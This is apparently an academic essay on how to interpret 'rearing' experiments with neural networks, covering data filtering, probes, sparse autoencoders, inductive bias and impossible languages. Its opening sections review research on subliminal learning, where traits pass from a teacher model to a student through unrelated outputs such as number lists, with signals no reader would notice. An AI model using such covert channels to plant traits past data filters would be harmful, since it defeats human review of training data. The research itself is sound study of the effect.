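The result is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any input, even noise, cannot move the student away from what the teacher learned. This holds only for small changes, and it is not guaranteed for a student with different starting weights. The calculation also does not show how much of the trait the student acquires.

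A version with handwritten digits is closer to a rearing study, because its student has learned nothing beforehand. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a teacher network with ten outputs for the ten digits and some extra outputs that nobody trains. Learning to classify digits also changes the teacher's extra outputs, because both sets of outputs depend on the same hidden layers. The student then learns to copy only the extra outputs, on artificial inputs. It learns to recognise digits without ever encountering a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs.

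Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is in language models. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the fine-tuning, but in only 13 percent without that instruction, compared with 9 percent before fine-tuning. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. When they undid the student's shift, more than half of the effect disappeared.

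Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the effect needs neither LoRA nor shared starting weights, although it is often much weaker without them. Among small Pythia models, when teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19 percent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. (The team had to train its own models that differed only in starting weights, because the published ones turned out to share them.) Shared weights therefore explain why the effect is strong between copies of one model, but they cannot be the whole explanation.

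Tang and colleagues also identified part of what carries the preference. They replaced each number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number first. In Pythia, 40 to 92 percent of the effect remained, and in OLMo, another family of models, 5 to 36 percent remained. In earlier experiments of this kind on larger models, most of the effect disappeared. So in at least some models, comparing number frequencies might reveal a signal that no reader would notice.

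An ability can pass from one model to another in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model trained to count letters answered general instructions, and a student trained on those answers improved at counting letters by up to 32.5 points. A student from a different model family showed no measurable improvement.

Most rearing studies are fairly safe from these problems because they start from random weights and use text written by people, most of it before any model with the feature existed. The danger arises when a researcher fine-tunes a trained model or trains on text that another model wrote. It may also arise when a model only selects the text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that researchers have transmitted traits by choosing examples from existing data that a biased teacher favours. The history of the weights and the text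 therefore matters as well as the text's content.

### Paris from a list of distances

Evidence can also be present in the training data but spread across many documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether a model can combine such evidence. The researchers gave five large cities code names and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements giving each one's distance and direction from other cities. One statement put "City 50337" 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. Each code-named city had about 5,000 such statements, and all the reference cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away so that no single statement would reveal the city's identity.

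One distance places the city on a circle around Sydney, and a few more leave only one location. When asked what City 50337 was, which country it was in or what people ate there, the model gave the answers for Paris more often than it did when asked about the other code names. It could not do this when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead of training on them, so it probably worked out the location during training. The effect was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated facts.

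The model had already read a great deal about Paris and lacked only the link between Paris and the code name. The experiment therefore shows that a model can recover a missing link, but not that it can learn a whole missing subject from hints. Later work found that narrow hints can have broad effects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions a model that was trained to give nineteenth-century bird names and then generally behaved as if it lived in that century.

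### The filter draws the line

Whether the distance from Sydney counts as direct evidence that City 50337 is Paris depends on the filter the experimenter chooses. If direct evidence must state the fact, the training data contained none. If it includes any statement that implies the fact when combined with others, all of the data were direct evidence.

The filters that Patil and colleagues built for grammar differ in how much they remove. Their filter for prepositional phrases removes the construction whatever words it contains. But as Dai and colleagues point out, some of the other filters, such as the one for agreement between a determiner and its noun ("these lights"), remove the construction only where it contains words from the test. Sentences with the same construction and different words stay in the training data and count as indirect evidence, although a filter like the one for prepositional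 phrases would remove them as direct evidence. If a network still passes the test after the narrower filtering, it can extend a construction to new words, which is a much smaller achievement than acquiring a construction that was absent from its training data.

Even a broad filter leaves sentences that meet some of its conditions for removal. Dai and colleagues took the sentences that passed each filter and most influenced the network's grammatical preferences, and counted how many of the filter's structural conditions each one met. These sentences partially met the conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of comparable random sentences. Some of them would have counted as direct evidence if the filter had one fewer condition.

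The distinction is still useful, but the first premise is true or false only relative to a stated filter. An experimenter can make that premise easier to satisfy by defining direct evidence narrowly, but any evidence the definition leaves out then counts against the third premise, that nothing left in the data supports the feature. Subliminal learning is an extreme case. The lists of numbers never mention cats, so the filter did remove all the direct evidence, and the third premise fails instead.

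### Probes that learn the task themselves

A stickleback can learn from the first dummy it meets, but a network with frozen weights cannot learn from a test. Scoring minimal pairs, for example, does not change the weights. The second premise is more likely to fail when the experimenter uses a probe to look for the feature, because the probe has to learn from labelled examples. For instance, a classifier that finds faces in the activations of a network trained without faces has itself been trained on faces.

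Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as on their materials. To measure the skill, they proposed a control task. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains it for parts of speech. A probe might label "walk" as a verb only because it has memorised that this word goes with this label. So the researcher assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, relabels the whole data set accordingly, and trains the same kind of probe on it. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

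selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If selectivity is high, the probe depends on something in the activations beyond its own capacity to memorise. Barez and colleagues note that if it is low, we can't tell whether the probe used the property or some irrelevant pattern.

This assumes that the activations cannot help with random labels, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. Its method, which prompts the model for the labels, scored about 94 percent on real parts of speech and 74 percent on random ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite. One likely reason is that activations usually encode the current word, which is enough to look up its random label. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can recover the word, as well as on the probe's skill.

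More recent studies use controls designed to test for a specific suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve a problem when inserted elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 of their main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

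A rearing study can go further, because the experimenter knows what the network has not encountered. The experimenter can test for a feature such as "the subject is plural" by training the probe on simple subjects and then applying it to subjects with a prepositional phrase. If the probe works there, it can't have learned the construction from its own training examples.

### Readable features in random networks

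A sparse autoencoder does not need labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each list of activations x from a few items in a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, and most of the z's are zero for any given input. Researchers look at the texts that make one z large. If these texts have something in common, such as legal vocabulary, researchers treat the direction as a candidate feature. Usually a language model writes a description of the candidate feature, and researchers score the description by how well a model can use it to predict where the direction is active.

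Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and to copies with random weights. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. To check the scoring, they also gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's usual code, and the scores fell to near chance.

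A random network still passes on information about its input, even though it has learned nothing about law or grammar. If a word always enters as the same list of numbers, its effects on later layers will be consistent, and the autoencoder can find a direction that is active for that word. The usual scores don't reveal how trained and random networks differ, but Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how widely each direction's activity spread over different words. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained network, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, and stayed lower in the random networks.

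Heap and colleagues cite two experiments by other researchers in which the scores separated trained from random networks more clearly, one on single-layer transformers and the other on networks trained on chess games. Their own results partly agree, since the gap was wider for their smallest models. Sparse autoencoders may still find something real, but a good score alone does not show that training produced the feature.

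Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They held parts of it at or near random values and applied it to trained language models. The descriptions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder, and the results for editing the model's behaviour were just as close. The team also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of all the features, and the best recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. This is a particular problem for rearing studies, since a feature whose direct evidence is missing may well be weak or rare, and an autoencoder could overlook it even if the network has it.

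The autoencoder's own training data matter too. Heap and colleagues trained theirs on 100 million tokens of general text, which is normal practice. In a rearing study, such text would contain the examples that the filter had removed, and the autoencoder could learn a direction for them. Training it on the filtered corpus avoids this.

### When to grant the two premises

No audit can show that a large corpus contains no direct evidence, so researchers should estimate how much the filter missed and test whether that amount could produce the result. They can do this by tightening the filter in stages and comparing each filtered corpus with one that has the same number of sentences removed at random. If the ability stays the same while the estimated leak shrinks from 120 sentences to 40 and then to 10, leakage is unlikely to be the cause. Adding known examples back is not a reliable test, because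 if a few leaked sentences were already enough to produce the ability, more would change nothing. Researchers should also define direct evidence before training begins, and report where the starting weights came from and whether any trained model wrote or selected the text.

For the second premise, a behavioural test with frozen weights and no worked examples in the prompt is enough to establish an ability. To establish a feature, the experimenter should fit the probe or autoencoder without examples of the removed material, then repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. If the feature also appears in the untrained copy, the experimenter can't attribute it to what the network learned from the remaining data, and the probe or autoencoder may have introduced it.

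## Inductive bias: what the learner brings without data

Suppose the filter removed all the training evidence for a feature, the test supplied none, and the network still developed the feature. The network's design may have favoured the feature, or the network may have generalized from related data. Both explanations can be true at once, because a network can't generalize from related data without some bias of its own.

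### Why data alone never settle a generalization

A learner's inductive bias is the set of preferences it brings to its data. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) introduces the idea with an example in which someone points at a blue triangle and calls it a "blick". One learner may conclude that blicks are triangles, and another that blicks are blue things. The blue triangle fits both conclusions, so the difference has to come from the learners.

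A larger training set can rule out some generalizations, but it always leaves others:

1. A training set is finite, so it gives the right answer for only a finite number of inputs.
2. For any input outside the set, we can write down two rules that agree on the whole training set but disagree about the new input.
3. The training set fits both rules perfectly, so by itself it doesn't favour either answer.
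4. A trained network gives some answer anyway, so something other than the training set must help to determine it.

A network with only two weights makes this concrete:

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A network that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has one training example, with inputs (1, 1) and correct answer 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly. For the new test input (1, 0), the network's output is w₁. Gradient descent, the standard optimizer, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. The two weights have the same effect here, so they always change by the same amount.

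| Learner | Final weights | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, starting from (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| The same, starting from (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| From (0, 0), with an optimizer whose steps are nine times as large for w₁ | (1.8, 0.2) | 1.8 |
| From (0, 0), with an objective that also penalizes w₂² | (2, 0) | 2 |
| An architecture in which both inputs share a single weight | (1, 1) from any start | 1 |

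All five learners fit the data perfectly, but their outputs for the new input range from 1 to 2. Architectural bias is only the part of this variation that comes from how the network is built, as in the last row.

A language model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces the model reads, is another source of bias. A rule such as "put the marker four pieces after the verb" is simple for a model whose pieces are words, but messier for one whose tokenizer splits "bookshelf" in two. The tokenizer is hard to classify because developers usually derive it from a corpus, so some of its bias comes from data. Starting weights from earlier training are hard to classify for the same reason.

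The argument also applies to related data. A network might combine "The sketch doesn't appear" and "She bought a sketch of lights" to produce "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". But both sentences also fit the rule that a verb agrees with the nearest noun before it, which would give "A sketch of lights don't appear". If the network gets the agreement right, it has used indirect evidence, and it also had a bias towards using that evidence one way rather than the other.

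Such a bias need not be about grammar and can be a general preference for simple descriptions. In *Language Models and Human Language Acquisition*, the linguist Alex Warstadt quotes an argument by Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier that describing English as nested phrases gives a simpler account of the whole language than describing it as strings of words. A learner that prefers simple descriptions can therefore use sentences of almost any kind as indirect evidence about a construction it has never seen.

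### Does the question still make sense?

If every generalization needs both data and a bias, asking which of them explains a feature may seem meaningless. Koffka made this point about electric current, no share of which belongs to the battery or to the wire. Senchuk also recalls Leibniz's reply to the slogan that nothing is in the intellect except what came from the senses, which was "except the intellect itself". Nobody denies that a learner contributes something, so an experiment that showed only this would add little.

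The objection is right about shares, but we can still ask whether the feature would disappear if the data or the learner were different, as we can with a change in the current. A small calculation illustrates this.

Let A and B be two rules that both fit all the direct evidence a learner has. Before it sees any related sentences, the learner gives A odds of either 1:4 or 4:1 against B. These prior odds represent its bias. Each related sentence is three times as likely if A is the true rule as if B is, a figure known as the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, after n such sentences,

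odds of A = prior odds × 3ⁿ

With prior odds of 1:4 and two related sentences, the odds are ¼ × 9 = 9:4, which is a probability of 9/13, or 0.69. The other cases work in the same way:

| | No related sentences | Two related sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds 1:4 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Prior odds 4:1 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Suppose the learner follows rule A whenever it gives that rule a probability above 0.5. At 0.69, it needs the data, because without them the probability falls to 0.20. At 0.80, it needs its favourable prior, because it has no related sentences to make up for a worse one. At 0.97, it would still follow A without the two sentences, or if it had started with the unfavourable prior.

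An ordinary rearing study corresponds to the right-hand column, since it removes the direct evidence but keeps the related sentences. If the feature survives, the learner could be in either row. Removing the related sentences too moves the learner to the left-hand column, where the value is 0.20 in one row and 0.80 in the other. Replacing the learner while keeping the data the same changes the row instead. But starting from the 0.97 cell, either change alone leaves the feature intact, so an experimenter who tries each separately might wrongly conclude that neither factor matters. Warstadt and Bowman similarly argue that showing a learner can do without some innate bias does not show that the bias is absent.

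The calculation also supports Koffka. The same two sentences raise the probability by 0.49 in the top row and by 0.17 in the bottom row, so they make no single, fixed contribution. The contributions do add up on a logarithmic scale (log odds = log prior odds + n log 3), but this doesn't separate the learner's share from the data's, because the 3 depends partly on whether the learner treats the related construction and the missing one as cases of the same rule. A learner that treats them as unrelated will find the related sentences equally likely under A and B. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, and since 1ⁿ = 1, no number of related sentences will change its odds.

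Real networks may behave less regularly than this. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), small transformers learned two rules for continuing sequences. A little data for one rule could stop a network from generalizing the other, while more could make generalization possible where it had failed before. In the example's terms, the likelihood ratio would start below 1 and later rise above it.

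### English questions that fit two rules

The most direct way to study inductive bias is to give different learners the same ambiguous data. McCoy, Frank and Linzen did this with a classic problem from Chomsky's work on language acquisition. Their networks learned to turn statements into questions, for example:

- The newts do see my yak who does fly.
- Do the newts see my yak who does fly?

Every question in the training data fitted two rules. One moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and the other moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The rules produce different questions from a sentence such as "The newts who don't fly do see my yak". The main-verb rule gives "Do the newts who don't fly see my yak?" and the first-auxiliary rule gives "Don't the newts who fly do see my yak?" The networks had seen statements like this, because half of their task was to copy sentences unchanged,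 but they had never seen one turned into a question.

The score is the share of these test questions that begin with the main verb's auxiliary, so a network that follows the first-auxiliary rule scores close to 0. McCoy and colleagues trained nine kinds of recurrent network, which read a sentence word by word, using 100 random seeds for each. They varied the type of unit and the type of attention, a mechanism that lets the network look back at earlier words while it writes its answer. Neither has an obvious connection with grammar, but among the networks that learned the training task, median scores ranged from 0.01 for the GRU, a common type of unit, without attention to 0.78 for the GRU with one form of attention. An LSTM's score rose from 0.05 to 0.43 when they limited the values in its memory. They suggest that without this limit the network can easily count words, and that counting favours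 the first-auxiliary rule.

Starting weights and the order of the examples mattered too. Networks of one design that differed only in their random seed scored from 0.17 to 0.90, so a researcher who had trained only one of them could have reported either rule as the design's bias.

A score of 0.78 doesn't show that a network favours grammatical structure in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* (2026) describes a criterion from Warstadt and Bowman, under which a learner is biased towards a hypothesis if it is particularly likely to adopt it across a range of environments. McCoy and colleagues had applied much the same test by adding a second task, in which networks put past-tense sentences into the present. For "My zebra by the yaks swam", the grammatical answer is "swims", but a network that makes verbs agree with the nearest noun will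 produce "swim". All the ordinary recurrent networks followed the nearest noun, with median scores of 0.04 or less, including those that had done well on questions. Their success with questions must have depended on something specific to that task.

Only one design did well on both tasks, with 0.99 on questions and 0.94 on tense. It combined words into phrases and phrases into sentences, following a tree that the experimenters supplied for each sentence. This complicates the comparison, because the tree-shaped network had a different architecture and also more information. McCoy and colleagues separated the two by giving some tree-shaped networks uninformative trees, and by marking the correct phrases with brackets in the input of ordinary networks. For questions, the median scores were:

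| | Without the correct phrases | With the correct phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRU | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Tree-shaped GRU | 0.05 | 0.99 |

The tree-shaped architecture adds 0.04 without the correct phrases and 0.64 with them. We can't divide the 0.99 between architecture and information, for the same reason we can't divide Koffka's current, but the table shows the result when either is missing.

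The team also crossed the learner with the data. They trained the ordinary GRU and the tree-shaped one on ambiguous questions, on data that clearly supported the main-verb rule, and on data that clearly supported the first-auxiliary rule:

| | Ambiguous data | Data for the main-verb rule | Data for the first-auxiliary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRU | First auxiliary | Main verb | First auxiliary |
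| Tree-shaped GRU | Main verb | Main verb | First auxiliary |

With clear data, both networks chose the right first word every time, so an experiment using only clear data would have shown no difference between the architectures. With only ambiguous data, the experimenters might have concluded that the ordinary network could not learn the main-verb rule. The bias works like prior odds that enough direct evidence can overcome, so it is easiest to detect when the data are ambiguous.

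One more experiment tested whether a GRU would apply what it learned from one construction to another. The researchers trained it on both tasks together, with clear data for one and ambiguous data for the other. Clear tense data raised the score on ambiguous questions only from 0.01 to 0.09, and clear question data raised the score on ambiguous tense sentences only from 0.04 to 0.17. This learner's likelihood ratio was evidently close to 1. When the researchers reworded the tense sentences to include auxiliaries such as "does", the tense score rose to 0.99. But they think this was probably not real transfer, because the question data happened to contain direct evidence for the tense task, namely the agreement pattern they had withheld from the tense data.

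### The same data with a different objective

McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalization may require an architecture with syntactic structure built in. Later experiments have weakened this conclusion by showing that networks without such structure can also adopt the main-verb rule when trained differently.

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained ordinary transformers on the same questions and tense sentences, and continued long after the networks had mastered the familiar types of sentence. The networks did poorly on the new type at first, but many later switched to the grammatical rule, a delayed generalization that researchers call grokking. Earlier studies had reported scores below 20 percent on these data sets, partly because training stopped once performance on familiar sentences levelled off. With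 longer training, the average reached 80 percent. Among transformers with 2 to 10 layers, those of medium depth switched most often, and the shallowest and deepest did so rarely or never.

The same architecture trained on the same data can appear to have opposite biases depending on when training stops, so a description of "the bias of transformers" is incomplete without the length of training.

The earlier studies had also used a different objective. In sequence-to-sequence training, the network reads the statement, and the objective scores only the question it produces. In language modelling, the network must predict every word, including those of the statement. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, compared five objectives on five tasks. Only language modelling led to good scores on all five, averaging about 75 percent on English questions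 and on tense. GRUs, which had favoured the first-auxiliary rule under the sequence-to-sequence objective, also adopted the main-verb rule when retrained with language modelling. McCoy's results therefore depended partly on the objective, but the comparisons between architectures still stand because every network in that study shared it.

Language modelling is not the only training objective with this advantage. The next-best objective, which differed only in not scoring the words of the statement, did equally well for some network sizes on German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones. On English questions, however, its best average was 60 percent.

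The training objective is part of the learner, but it also affects what a network can learn from the data, so the same text can be better or worse evidence under different objectives. For example, a network that never has to predict the words of a statement gets no direct reward for learning how statements are put together.

Averages over seeds can be misleading here. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, a 2025 study of 79 transformers, found that networks with perfect scores on familiar questions split into two groups, one following the main-verb rule and the other the first-auxiliary rule. An average near 50 percent may therefore mean that half the networks follow each rule, not that each network follows neither consistently.

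### Why variety in the data matters

Ahuja and colleagues then asked why language modelling favours the grammatical rule. Moving the first auxiliary looks simpler than finding the main verb, but a language model has to account for whole sentences. They therefore wrote complete grammars for a simple agreement task and scored each one by Bayes' rule, adding the logarithm of its prior probability, which is higher for shorter grammars, to the logarithm of the probability it gives the data. They did this for a training set with 12 types of sentence and for one with 120 types:

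| Grammar | 12 types: prior + fit = total | 120 types: prior + fit = total |
|---|---|---|
| Nested phrases; verb agrees with its subject | −169 − 34 = −203 | −367 − 639 = −1006 |
| Word by word; verb agrees with nearest noun | −190 − 30 = −220 | −619 − 616 = −1235 |
| Any kind of word can follow any other | −51 − 121 = −172 | −58 − 2297 = −2355 |

The total closest to zero is the best. With 12 types, the crude grammar that allows any order is best. With 120 types, the grammar of nested phrases is best by a wide margin because it is much shorter than the word-by-word grammar, even though it fits the data slightly worse.

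Transformers followed the same pattern. Both training sets contained 50,000 sentences, but transformers trained on 120 sentence types made the main verb agree with its subject almost every time, while those trained on 12 types did so about half the time. A preference for short descriptions would explain this, but only together with varied data, because the word-by-word grammar becomes unwieldy only when it has to cover many sentence types. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from two training sets for one task. Ahuja and colleagues do not claim that the networks contain such grammars.

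Earlier work had concluded that transformers find it harder to generalize to new sentence structures than to new words in familiar structures, which seemed to be a weakness of the architecture. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) traces the difference to the training data, which had included fewer types of example for the structures than for the words.

Architecture can still matter when the objective and data stay the same. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) added a stack to the attention mechanism of transformers. A stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits phrases nested inside other phrases. On question formation, these transformers had a much stronger bias towards the grammatical rule than standard ones. Unlike McCoy's tree-shaped networks, they did this without being given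 the phrase boundaries. The size of the effect varied between tasks, so even this bias depends on the data.

### Languages that no human speaks

Researchers can also look for a bias by keeping the learner fixed and changing the language. If a network learns English more easily than an altered version that is equally predictable in principle, the difference must come from how the network learns.

Chomsky and several other linguists had claimed that language models learn impossible languages, meaning ones that no child could acquire naturally, just as well as possible ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this with a small version of GPT-2. They rewrote an English corpus according to various unnatural rules and trained new networks on each version, with five seeds apiece. In some versions they shuffled the words of each sentence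 at random, or in a fixed order that depended only on the sentence's length. In others they reversed all or part of the sentence. The subtlest versions replaced the ending of a verb with a marker, s for singular or p for plural, and placed it four words later:

- Control: He clean s his very messy bookshelf.
- Altered: He clean his very messy bookshelf s.

Perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the text, was lowest for English throughout training and highest for the random shuffles. The gap from English was much smaller for the reversals and tiny for the displaced markers. In a more specific test, the control networks did predict the marker better. GPT-2 also learned the counting rule, but less well. Of the rule's two unnatural versions, it did better on the one that counted tokens than the one that counted words, because the tokenizer made that version easier.

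*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, a 2025 commentary, objects that the languages GPT-2 found difficult are simply more complex or more random. This is right about random shuffling, which destroys information, so any learner will predict the result less well. It is less convincing for rules that can be undone. Suppose f is a fixed rule that turns every English sentence x into a different altered sentence f(x). Then

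P(f(x)) = P(x)

because the altered sentence occurs exactly as often as the original. A perfect predictor of English that also knew the rule would do equally well on both languages. This covers the fixed shuffles and the reversals, so if GPT-2 finds those harder, part of the explanation lies in GPT-2.

Kallini and colleagues suggest that the bias is a preference for information locality, which need not concern grammar. In ordinary text, words that help to predict each other tend to be close together, and shuffling moves them apart. They attribute this preference to the objective of predicting the next word. If they are right, it isn't an architectural bias. As a partial check on the architecture, they removed the component that encodes each word's position in the transformer, and their main findings held.

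Tim Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, raises a more specific problem with the displaced markers. Linguists do not find it remarkable that languages prefer a marker next to the verb to one four words away. They find it remarkable that when languages do relate distant positions, they rely on phrases and never on counting. The control language has no distant marker, so the comparison mixes up counting with distance. Hunter proposes comparing two languages that both move the marker:

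- By counting: He clean it with a big s red broom.
- By phrase: He clean it s with a big red broom.

In the second sentence, the marker follows the verb's object, however long the object is. Hunter's objection seems correct, and it limits what the experiment can show about counting, but it does not affect the results for the shuffled languages. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds that the ranking of languages from less to more impossible is arbitrary, since no theory specifies how much worse one violation is than another.

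Attempts to extend the experiment have given conflicting results. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six alterations of each. The natural version was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, close to the 27 expected by chance. Swapping neighbouring words made eight of the nine languages harder to learn, but complete reversal made only two harder. They concluded that GPT-2 doesn't separate possible from impossible languages.

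This result also calls for caution. Many pairs of learning curves were almost identical, so counting which was lower gives a trivial difference the same weight as a large one. The paper reports about 81 hours of computing for 81 networks at an hour each, which leaves room for only one run per network, and McCoy's results show how much a seed can matter. Ziv and colleagues also used a different tokenizer from Kallini's team and, unlike them, did not raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training. They admit that such choices could reverse the pattern, but reply that a sound measure of ease of learning should not be so fragile. That is a reasonable complaint about the measure, but if changing the tokenizer or the training schedule does reverse the result, those choices are themselves part of the learner's bias.

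*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again found English easier. The final loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.83 for English, 1.63 for a version with an unnatural rule for negation, and 1.81 for reversed English. It also had only one run per language. Reversed English was slightly harder than English in one study, often no harder in another, and much harder in the latest. Until someone varies the tokenizer, training schedule and corpus separately, we cannot tell from these experiments which part of the learner is responsible.

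Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, propose changing a model's architecture, data and objective step by step to find designs that separate possible from impossible languages more as humans do. For example, current models retain earlier words almost perfectly, and weakening that memory might strengthen their bias towards locality. The chosen designs would need a final test on languages that were not used to choose them, because the researchers might only have fitted their models to a list of examples.

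*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a 2026 reply by coauthors of the original study, points out that people can learn impossible languages too. In a 2003 experiment, adults learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Hunter allows for this, since adults may learn an impossible language with abilities other than those children use to acquire language. His view depends on whether a learner finds phrase-based rules easier than counting rules.

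The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that researchers who use language models to argue that children need no innate grammar want models without human-like biases, while those who present models as good analogues of human learners want the biases to match. Both can be right only if the bias that models and humans share is general, such as locality, and not specific to language.

### Networks that have learned nothing

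An untrained baseline is the same network with random weights, measured the same way as the trained one. It has had no training data, so anything researchers find in it must come from the architecture, the way they drew the random weights, the test inputs or the measuring tool.

Ahuja and colleagues used such a baseline to check a pruning method, which switches off some of a transformer's attention heads and leaves the weights unchanged. They suspected that a transformer trained on ambiguous questions might contain both rules at once, and used pruning to look for them. At one point in training, the whole network followed the main-verb rule on 30 percent of the test questions. Keeping only one set of heads raised this to 100 percent, and keeping only another lowered it to 0, while the network still handled familiar questions correctly.

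However, they had chosen the heads for the main-verb rule using 100 examples of the withheld type of question, so the pruning might have created the rule instead of finding it. To check, they pruned networks with random weights in the same way. This produced neither rule, which makes it unlikely that pruning alone was responsible. A second comparison is more informative because it used a fully trained network, which has far more structure for pruning to use than a random one. When they added training examples that clearly supported the first-auxiliary rule, pruning could no longer find the main-verb rule, so whether pruning could find it depended on the training data.

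If a feature appears in an untrained network, as researchers have reported for units that respond to faces, then training isn't necessary to produce a feature that passes the test used to detect it. The trained network's feature may still be a different one, because training changes the weights and may replace the original feature with a similar one. Researchers would have to follow the feature through training to find out.

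If the feature is missing from the untrained baseline, training was needed, but the architecture may still have favoured it. For example, McCoy's tree-shaped network would have produced meaningless strings of words with random weights, and nobody testing it then could have guessed that it would adopt the main-verb rule on ambiguous data 99 percent of the time. The network's bias affected how it learned, so the bias became visible only after training. An untrained baseline reveals even less about the objective and the optimizer, since neither has affected the network yet.

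## Grammar learned from sentences that lack the construction

The third premise of the argument from survival is that nothing left in the data supports the feature. Linguists have argued about a similar premise since the 1960s because Chomsky's case for innate grammar depends on it. With language models, researchers can test the premise by removing a construction from the training text, and then removing other sentences from which the model might learn it.

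### Childhood as a deprivation experiment

Linguists call Chomsky's reasoning, which treats every childhood as a deprivation experiment, the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* sets out the argument in five steps, which come to this:

1. A child has to find the correct rule among many possible ones.
2. The speech that children hear is finite, noisy and sometimes misleading, and it fails to rule out most of the competing rules.
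3. Children reliably arrive at the correct rule anyway.
4. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learner could do this from the same speech.
5. Children must therefore have biases specific to language that lead them to the correct rule.

The standard example is whether English yes/no questions are formed by moving the main verb's auxiliary or the first auxiliary in the sentence. A question such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" would show which rule is correct, but by one count such questions make up less than 0.1 percent of the sentences spoken to children. In one experiment, children between about three and four and a half got these questions right 38 percent of the time, and older children, up to almost six, got them right 80 percent of the time.

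The second step is that direct evidence is rare and that the rest of the child's experience doesn't help, but counting can show only the first of these claims.

A language model trained on filtered text bears on the fourth step. If a network with no built-in grammar acquires the rule from text without direct evidence, at least one general-purpose learner can do it, and the fifth step no longer follows. Success would show that such learning is possible, but not that children learn this way, because a network gets a correction after every word of written text and children don't. The result is also weaker if the network needs far more text than the 10 to 50 million words a child may hear by the age of five. A failure would prove even less, since another general-purpose learner might succeed.

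### Fifteen filters and two architectures

Patil and colleagues applied the method using fifteen filters, which cover agreement, reflexive pronouns, passives, quantifiers, and negative polarity items (words such as "ever" and "any" that need a suitable environment, like a negation or a question). Twelve of the filters target a type of structure, and the other three remove a construction only where it contains words from the test.

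On the tests that a filter targeted, average accuracy fell by 5.4 percentage points to 67 percent for the LSTMs, and by 4.6 points to 69 percent for the transformers. Guessing gives 50 percent, so the networks lost roughly a fifth to a quarter of their advantage over guessing.

The averages also hide large differences. These are some of the results, in percent, with full data and after filtering:

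| Test pair | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| A sketch of lights doesn't/*don't appear | 81 → 58 | 82 → 74 |
| Only/*Even Bill would ever complain | 98 → 92 | 92 → 63 |
| Tara thinks that she/*herself sounded like Wayne | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No man has revealed more than/*at least 5 forks | 77 → 68 | 86 → 80 |
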